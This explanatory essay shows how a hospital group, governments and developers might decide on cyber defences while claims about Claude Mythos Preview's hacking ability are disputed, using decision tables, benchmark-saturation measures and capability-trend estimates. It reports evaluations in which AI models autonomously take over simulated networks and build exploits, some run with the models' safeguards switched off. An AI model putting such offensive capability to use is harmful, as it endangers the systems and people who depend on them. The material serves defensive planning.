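# Deciding on security and safety when claims about a single AI model are disputed

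## The problem: a disputed claim and a decision that cannot wait

AI developers regularly announce that a new model can do something earlier models could not. Such an announcement is a single-model claim, which is a statement, usually by the developer or a critic, that one named AI model can do a particular thing. When the claimed ability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems, other people have to decide whether to spend money, write rules or hold back products in response. They rarely have time to wait until the dispute over the claim is settled.

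Besides the disputed claim, decision-makers have the aggregate trend, which is how capability has changed over time across many models and tests. A developer can exaggerate what one model does while models in general are improving fast, so a critic who is right about the exaggeration can still be wrong about the danger. Most of the methods for deciding in this position come from engineers and policy analysts outside AI, who developed them for problems such as planning a city's water supply under a changing climate, where experts also disagree and a reservoir takes years to build.

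### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not plan to make generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a weakness in software, an exploit is a working way of using that weakness, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-days, meaning flaws the software's makers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to break, for 27 years.

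Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan for using the model for defence first. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

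*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post published the same day, added evidence for the claim. It reported an experiment in which Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, whereas Anthropic's previous best model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The post also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for a serious exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. If that holds generally, more people can mount a skilled attack, and an organisation that relied on the scarcity of experts loses some of its protection.

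Outsiders could check little of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing them would have helped attackers, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that the secrecy made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They instead published cryptographic hashes of their documents. A hash is a short fingerprint that lets anyone confirm later that a document existed when the hash was published and has not changed since. They were to publish the documents once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after Anthropic reported each flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

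### The disagreement

Experts disagreed within days of the announcement. On 13 April, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called it "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), a post on his blog, Schneier on Security. He also wrote that the people panicking are right about the problem, but that no one knows whether the big change just happened, happened six months earlier, or is six months away. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security and a 25-year industry veteran, told Fortune (2026) that the model might well help to find a great many problems, but he doubted that this was what mattered most.

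Four days after the first post, Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that the public had seen a "highlight reel". Outsiders did not know how often the model raised false alarms, and a tool that reports many false flaws alongside real ones still needs skilled people to sort them. Other doubters, several of them cited in Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, reported that cheap open-weight models could spot some of the same flaws. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, because its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. The finding makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional, but it also suggests that part of the ability was already available to anyone who wanted it, whatever access limits a developer set.

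The first government test produced a result between the competing claims. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The model could take over small, weakly defended networks on its own. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

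More ordinary testing would not have ended the argument quickly, because many of the tests could no longer tell the best models apart. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest level anyone has observed. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, roughly the difference chance alone would produce. The index runs from 0 to 1. A gap of two standard errors gives 0.02, which means the benchmark still separates the leading models. When the gap is only half a standard error, the index is 0.78 and the ranking at the top is mostly noise. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study were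 saturated.

Mythos Preview mostly saturated Anthropic's existing tests, so Carlini and colleagues turned to unknown flaws in real software, but they then had to withhold that evidence. Two months later, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public record and found that several benchmarks first used to compare the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were also so near their ceiling that they could hide a real difference. Equal scores on a saturated benchmark therefore don't support a sceptic's case. By June, Epoch AI judged that the advance in building exploits was large, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the advance in finding vulnerabilities was still unclear.

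### Risk and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists lay out a choice as a table. Each row is an act, each column is a state, meaning one of the ways the world may turn out to be, and each cell holds the consequence of that act in that state. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, illustrates it with roulette, where the acts are bets and the states are the slots in which the ball can land. On a wheel with 37 slots every number has a chance of 1 in 37. The usual payout is 35 to 1, so a gambler loses on average 1/37 of each stake, about 2.7%. This is a decision under risk: the probabilities are known, and the standard rule is to weight each consequence by the probability of its state and pick the act with the best average. (Safety writers use the word more loosely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define risk as the combination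 of the probability and severity of a harm, whether or not anyone knows the probability.)

In the Mythos dispute, the columns might read "the claim was accurate" and "the claim was overstated", with no known odds for either. Two competent advisers could put the probability of the first at 80% and at 20%, and the standard rule would give them different answers. This is deep uncertainty, in which the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. Helgeson extends the term to cases where they also lack a full list of possible actions, or disagree about what the outcomes are worth. They may still have some evidence. The AI Security Institute's results rule out the view that Mythos Preview could do nothing new, but they do not quantify the threat to a particular network. *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) collects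 the methods for planning in such conditions.

### Two errors, and the cost of waiting

Acting on a disputed claim that turns out to be false wastes money and staff time, and it can leave bad rules in place long after the scare has passed. Ignoring one that turns out to be true leaves systems open to an attack that preparation would have stopped. Bengio and colleagues call the tension between these errors the evidence dilemma, which arises because AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier edition of their work on why ignoring a true claim can be the worse error, since it may be too late to mitigate the harm after a sudden leap in capability.

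The natural response is to wait for proof, but people disagree about how much to require. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that AI policies that commit a government heavily should rest on a high standard of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard leads to systematic neglect of some dangers, especially unprecedented ones. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings. Casper and colleagues want the first rules to produce evidence, for example by requiring documentation and disclosure. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Bommasani's group set its high standard for heavy commitments, and a small step that is easy to reverse needs less proof than a large one that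 is hard to reverse.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, itself an AI developer, reach a similar conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper about AI with broad human-level abilities, accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. It defers only risks that would remain implausible after any foreseeable improvement in capability. Hacking by AI was already much more than plausible by April 2026, so it is not a risk that this approach would defer.

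Waiting is therefore another option in the table. It has a consequence in every column, and some of those consequences are bad.

### Who has to decide

An organisation's security chief usually cannot examine the model at all, but still has to decide how fast to install patches, which old systems to cut off from the network, what to buy, whom to hire and what to tell the board. Borah (2026), in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, argues that the first priority is to close the gap between finding flaws and fixing them, since AI makes flaws easier to find but fixing them is still slow. Borah works for a company that sells AI security products and so benefits when customers feel urgency, but the AI Security Institute, which sells nothing, also recommended the core of the advice (prompt updates, access control and good logs).

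A government agency decides for many organisations at once. It can test a model itself, as the institute did, or it can publish advice, require hospitals or power companies to meet a standard, or restrict the model. Its mistakes affect more organisations than a single company's do, and its rules are slow to undo.

The AI developer has to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. It has the best evidence, but also a commercial stake in how people interpret that evidence. Its decision shapes everyone else's. Schneier and Lie objected that a private company was deciding alone which infrastructure got defended first, and that when it missed something in the software running a hospital, the people harmed would be people who had no say in the decision.

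### The hospital group

The worked examples from here on use an invented group of six hospitals with twelve security staff and a security budget of $6 million a year. The group takes 30 days on average to install a critical patch, and it owns many medical devices that only the manufacturer may update. It was not among the first Glasswing partners. Its figures show how the calculations work and are not estimates for any real hospital.

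Suppose a serious attack would cost the group $40 million in lost operations and repairs, and the chance of one is normally 0.5% a month. If the claim about Mythos Preview was accurate and attackers soon get similar tools, the chance rises to 1.5% a month. A programme to cut patching time from 30 days to 7 would cost $1.5 million and bring the chance back to 0.5%. The programme's lead time, the time between deciding on it and having it work, is four months.

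The security chief can start the programme now, or wait six months in the hope of proof and start it only if the claim holds up. Waiting delays protection from month four to month ten. If the claim is accurate, each of those six extra months adds a 1% chance of losing $40 million, which is an expected loss of $0.4 million a month, or $2.4 million in total. The table shows the costs that differ between the two options, in millions of dollars.

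| Act | The claim was accurate | The claim was overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wait six months for proof | 1.5 + 2.4 = 3.9 | 0 |

Waiting saves $1.5 million in one column and loses $2.4 million in the other. Two assumptions also make waiting look better than it is. The calculation assumes that proof arrives within six months, and that if the claim is overstated, the monthly chance of attack stays at 0.5% for good. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including some in healthcare. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If that is even roughly right, an overstated claim about one model only postpones the higher chance of attack, and the right-hand zero is too low.

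The hospital group has yet to examine the evidence that would show whether the claim is right. Its security chief first has to establish exactly what is in dispute, check whether the trend holds without the disputed claim, and weigh evidence of uneven quality. The chief then has to sort the possible actions by what the group would lose by taking them if the claim is wrong, choose among them, and test the plan against many possible futures. After that, the chief has to set the budget and timing. Governments and AI developers also have to choose safeguards at this stage.

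## Finding out exactly what is disputed

People who disagree about Claude Mythos Preview are often disputing different claims. The statement that the model is dangerously good at hacking contains at least five: the ability is real, it is new, it is a large jump over earlier models, it works against defended systems, and nobody else has it. Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily refute the others.

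Anthropic's announcement also covered two skills together: finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it. Epoch AI separates them, and the evidence for one is quite a bit stronger than for the other. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender often needs only to find the vulnerability, since a programmer can usually fix it without building an exploit.

### Whether the ability is real and new

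The best early outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small test system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Tasks like these test one skill at a time, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a second simulation built around computers that control industrial machinery. It was still improving when it reached the institute's cap on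 computing, so a tester with more money might have got further.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that the model found thousands of serious flaws in real software. Carlini and colleagues had outside contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and the contractors agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic paid the contractors and sorted the reports before they saw them. Because of that sorting, the 89% figure doesn't show how many false alarms the model raised.

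Whether any of this was new depends on whether the skill is finding flaws or building exploits. Cal Newport argued that it was not new, citing a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities it was given, and noting that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. His argument is good for finding flaws but weaker for building exploits against difficult targets. When Carlini and colleagues ran their models against about a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs.

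### How large the jump was

By June, Epoch AI had judged that the advance in building exploits was large. Some of the earlier disagreement about its size came from two confusions.

People had tested different versions of the model under one name. Anthropic had let some testers use an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through its development, and the version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. Sceptics were right that the early checkpoint was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows the difference, with results for a newer checkpoint than the institute had first tested. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The older checkpoint and GPT-5.5 had each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

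With only ten attempts each, two models that both succeed half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. The gap on The Last Ones could therefore be luck, but the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no other model had done by then.

The other confusion came from saturated benchmarks. A benchmark can be saturated at a score well below 100%, because some of its questions are faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a widely used hacking benchmark, were described too vaguely to be solved as intended, and it suspected that the benchmark was already essentially saturated. Percentages near the top are also easy to misread. On one benchmark, the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% for Opus 4.6 to 16.9% for Mythos Preview. Newport called the corresponding rise in score, from 66.6% to 83.1%, solid incremental progress.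 Benchmarks on which models still score low are better for measuring a jump. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete a whole attack scenario, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and the later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%.

No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at public records instead. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model equal to elite security researchers, though the model had not found new kinds of flaw.

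A spike like this can come from better tools or from more searching. Glasswing's credits could pay for a great deal of searching, and OpenAI was funding a programme of its own. The May figure is 3.6 times the baseline. If organisations had tripled their spending on searches, and each dollar had found as many flaws as before, spending alone would explain a threefold rise, leaving a factor of only 1.2 for better tools. This calculation probably understates the tools' contribution, because the easy flaws are found first, so extra searching normally finds fewer per dollar. But nobody has published the spending figures needed to settle the question, and Epoch AI could not say how much better the model was on a fixed budget. It thought the practical gains lay more in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

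### The curl result

Sceptics had one good case in which AI tools had already searched the code. This was curl, a data-transfer program and code library with tens of billions of installations. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for confirmed vulnerabilities.

In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the report to Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. According to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype about the model had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier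 tools had.

One explanation, which Epoch AI leaned towards, is that those tools had already caught whatever Mythos Preview could have found. Events since then make it more likely that plenty of flaws remained and the scan missed them. Weeks after the scan, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting its next release, and by November it had confirmed 81 for the year, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. That post describes a free Anthropic scanning service, which had just sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The two scans are hard to compare because the maintainers had recently raised their bar for what counts as a vulnerability, and Stenberg did not know which model the service used.

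The May scan was a single pass by an unnamed operator over one unusually well-maintained program. It is evidence against a large improvement in the model's ability to find flaws. It doesn't show whether the model can build exploits, since nobody asked it to. In the same post, Stenberg also called AI tools significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional code analyser, and reported that curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate.

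### Whether it works against defended systems

The spring results leave this question open. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. Newport also relayed security researcher Philo Groves's objection that the model's attack on Firefox had required testers to turn off some common protections.

In an update of 30 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber agency, took the model's trouble with more complex, divided networks in the UK test as support for the view that existing controls, properly set up, still slow AI attacks. But the AI Security Institute had already warned against reading much into the result on the Cooling Tower simulation, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of it. The newer checkpoint then finished the simulation.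 Existing controls may well slow attackers, but the earlier failure on Cooling Tower was poor evidence that they do.

Eight months after the announcement, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests of later models on a harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of the OpenAI models in the title beat the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

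The word "defended" also needs to be split, because a network can be well configured without anyone watching it for intruders. By December 2026, AI models could beat a well-configured simulated network, but these tests don't show whether they could beat people who notice an intruder and respond.

### Who else has the ability

The most widely quoted challenge to Mythos Preview came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported giving small, cheap models the code from two of Anthropic's showcase discoveries. For a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, AISLE isolated the function (a short, self-contained block of code) that contained it, explained what the function did, and asked eight models to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11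 per million tokens (word fragments). The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. Even with a hint about what to consider, only one of the eight models recovered the full reasoning, and one classified the code as safe.

After publication, a reader asked whether the models could also recognize when a flaw had been fixed. AISLE gave seven models the corrected FreeBSD function, and most still reported a vulnerability, raising false alarms in 13 of 19 runs. If that rate held across a program in which one function in a thousand was flawed, a reviewer would face about 680 false alarms for every real flaw. Fort conceded that because the models had received the right function, their scores were an upper bound for an unaided search.

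Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much that help had mattered. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and let each model try eight times per flaw. Three of the five were leading commercial models, including Opus 4.6. None of the 40 attempts on each flaw produced a complete and correct answer, though two came close on FreeBSD and one on OpenBSD. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, the three commercial models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, but one of them missed the OpenBSD flaw on all eight attempts. Most of the difficulty evidently lies in finding the relevant code, which AISLE had done for the models.

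However, eight attempts are too few to rule out success by a patient attacker. A model that finds a flaw once in a hundred tries will find nothing in eight tries 92% of the time, but has a 95% chance of finding it in 300. Semgrep similarly argued that a model that needs ten runs is still good value at a tenth of the price. At Anthropic, Carlini and colleagues also searched this way, running their system about a thousand times on OpenBSD for just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

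Fort then tried the harder task with a simple program, described in *System Over Model*, that passes every file in a codebase to a cheap model and makes the model re-examine its own findings. Given the whole file, six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly did not flag the patched version in 17 of 18. Fort also ran the program over about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks, and AISLE reviewed the top 30 to 40. Several of those were real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. The project's computing cost less than $100 in total. However, the tests did not include the OpenBSD flaw, and Fort expected the program to miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full product had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

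Fort claims more for that full product. Fort's *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* cites counts of public credits as evidence. AISLE and Anthropic are each credited with three vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, and AISLE leads five to one in an April release of OpenSSL. Such counts depend on how long each company searched each program, and they omit whatever Anthropic had found but not yet published. Fort limits the claim to finding flaws and does not say that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. AISLE's cheap models had described how an exploit might work, but AISLE never ran any of those exploits.

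There was also less evidence for cheap models than it seemed. Newport listed Fort's experiment and a statement by the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, as separate findings. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the executive had been quoting Fort's experiment.

### Whether the dispute changes the decision

A decision-maker can stop following most of these arguments after listing the interpretations of the dispute that the evidence still allows and working out the best action under each. If the same action is best under every interpretation, the dispute does not matter to that decision. If one interpretation would change the action, that is the one to investigate.

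The hospital group's table in the previous section had one column for an overstated claim, but a claim can be overstated in different ways. Perhaps no model gives attackers much help, or perhaps the ability is real and Anthropic exaggerated only in suggesting that nobody else had it. The table below separates these cases. It uses the earlier figures, in which the programme costs $1.5 million and takes four months to work, and each month of higher risk costs an expected $0.4 million. For the case in which only Mythos Preview has the ability, we assume that attackers get something similar at the end of month nine. The table again shows only the costs that differ, in millions of dollars.

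| Reading | Start now | Wait six months for proof |
|---|---|---|
| No model gives attackers much help | 1.5 | 0 |
| Only Mythos Preview has the ability, and attackers get it after nine months | 1.5 | 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| Cheap models already give attackers the ability | 1.5 | 1.5 + 2.4 = 3.9 |

The sceptics' argument about cheap models belongs in the bottom row, where waiting costs $2 million more than it does if Anthropic's model is unique. If the model is unique, the group could delay the programme for five months and lose nothing, because protection would arrive just as attackers caught up. But if cheap models are good enough, attackers have already caught up. AISLE's finding therefore weakens Anthropic's claim to have something special and strengthens the case for defending quickly.

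ASD drew that conclusion in its April update, writing that researchers had reproduced many of the model's flaw-finding techniques with inexpensive open-weight models, that defenders could not treat such abilities as rare, and that it was no longer safe to assume hostile actors would lag many months behind. *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, by another security vendor, Vidoc Security, likewise urged defenders to prepare for abilities that are already public.

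ASD claimed more than AISLE's experiment could support, since AISLE had told the models where to look and had built no exploits. But the hospital group doesn't need the stronger claim to justify its programme. One year of working protection pays for the programme if AI raises the monthly chance of a serious attack by about 0.31 percentage points (0.0031 × $40 million × 12 ≈ $1.5 million). The worked example assumed a rise of one full point, so the programme would still be worth buying if cheap models supplied only a third of that rise.

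Later reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) fit this reading. At the start of November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September. The agency said the attacks were cheap largely because attackers could combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. An organisation that patches as slowly as the hospital group is exposed to such attacks whether or not any model is good at finding unknown flaws.

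The hospital group's decision also doesn't depend on what caused the spike in reported vulnerabilities, because its security staff have more patches to install either way. A forecaster, however, needs to know how much of the spike came from ability and how much from spending.

For Anthropic, by contrast, whether other models could build exploits reliably was central to the decision to withhold its model. If only its model can do this, limiting access gives defenders several months to prepare. If cheap models can do it too, the limits mostly inconvenience defenders who were left off the access list. The evidence in spring showed that others could already find many flaws, but nobody had shown a cheap model building exploits as Mythos Preview did.

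The hospital group should keep its money only if the claim in the top row of the table is true, and that claim covers every model from every developer. A strong result for Mythos Preview can refute the claim, but after a weak result, all the other models would still need checking before the claim could be established.

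## Checking that the trend holds without the disputed claim

The claim that would let the hospital group keep its money is about all AI models, so the security chief needs evidence about models in general. That evidence also has to hold up if Anthropic exaggerated, so the trend has to be estimated without Mythos Preview.

### How to estimate a trend

The most common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models, estimates it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

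P(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b)

P(L) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human L hours, and b sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, the chance is one half, so H is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter (a quarter of H if b is 1). A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are in terms of human working time, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

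Researchers then plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Here t is the time in months, H0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time. Over twelve months the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d). METR chose an exponential because it fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Progress could also level off, but the data so far show no slowing from which to estimate a ceiling.

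Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index. This kind of index gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, using the values that best fit the results. It can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the leading models' scores since early 2025. A model above the line is ahead of the trend by the number of months until the line reaches its score.

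### The trend without Mythos Preview

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the time horizon at an 80% success rate had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Neither estimate includes the disputed model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. AISI also ran the tests itself, so a sceptic doesn't have to trust any developer's scores.

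A curve fitted to a handful of models might depend heavily on one of them. The usual check is to refit the curve several times, leaving out a different model each time. When AISI did this with the February data, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Someone who distrusts Anthropic entirely might want to leave out all of its models at once, which is a stricter test than AISI reported.

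Other data give similar doubling times. AISI calculated from METR's results that the horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 if Mythos Preview is excluded, and every 4.0 months if it is included. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to hacking with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

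| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Growth over twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 8 | 2.8 times |
| Hacking, Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3 times |
| Hacking, February 2026, slowest result with one model dropped | 5.0 | 5.3 times |
| Hacking, February 2026, all models | 4.7 | 5.9 times |
| Software, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 | 7.2 times |
| Hacking, February 2026, fastest result with one model dropped | 4.1 | 7.6 times |
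| Software, with Mythos Preview | 4.0 | 8.0 times |

Including Mythos Preview in the software data raises the estimate of yearly growth by about a tenth. AISI doubled its own estimate of yearly growth between November and February, before anyone outside Anthropic was arguing about Mythos Preview. METR had tested only an early version of the model, so the stronger April version might have raised the software estimate further.

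On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If Anthropic had never built the model and progress had stayed on that trend, another model would have reached the same score around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 across the whole interval. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead, by about 3 months (1 to 5), and AISI found it well above AISI's own trend too. The newest results were therefore above the trend even without the disputed model, although AISI could not tell whether the trend had steepened or two models had just jumped ahead.

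Work published later in the year gives no reason to think progress stopped. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, though its full title adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hacking is probably among the fastest-improving abilities, because a computer can check whether an exploit works and developers can train models on the result.

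The trend may also be getting steeper. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This is poor evidence for anyone who already doubts Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that it saw and they cannot.

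### Errors that all the data share

Dropping models one at a time can show that a single result distorts the trend, but it can't reveal any of the several errors that affect every model.

The tests have too few long tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. If a model passes every task, its horizon is beyond the longest one, but the test can't measure how far beyond.

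METR also has trouble measuring individual models precisely. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post by a METR researcher on Planned Obsolescence, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. For the early version of Mythos Preview, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. METR labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was using then.

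The same post shows how quickly a forecast can go wrong. In January 2026, its author predicted that the leading horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, after the Opus 4.6 result, the author raised the guess to over 100 hours.

Computing limits matter at least as much. AISI's doubling times come from tests that stopped a model after 2.5 million tokens per task. Long tasks need more tokens, so the limit cuts them off first, and newer models make better use of extra computing than older ones. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the leading model's time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Changing only the test's token limit therefore produced a sevenfold increase, equal to about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time.

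The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the same ratio applied to the February estimate, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 2.9, and the horizon would grow 17-fold in a year instead of 5.9-fold. No entry in the table above comes close to that. A determined attacker can use more than 2.5 million tokens, so the table may understate how much such an attacker gains each year.

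Human times are another source of error, though they affect the slope less than one might expect. AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks, and had few timings for the six longest. If every human time is too short by the same factor k, the true horizon is k × H0 × 2^(t/d), which starts from a different level but has the same doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found a similar pattern in METR's data, where a large systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For instance, if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and true growth would be faster than measured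 growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

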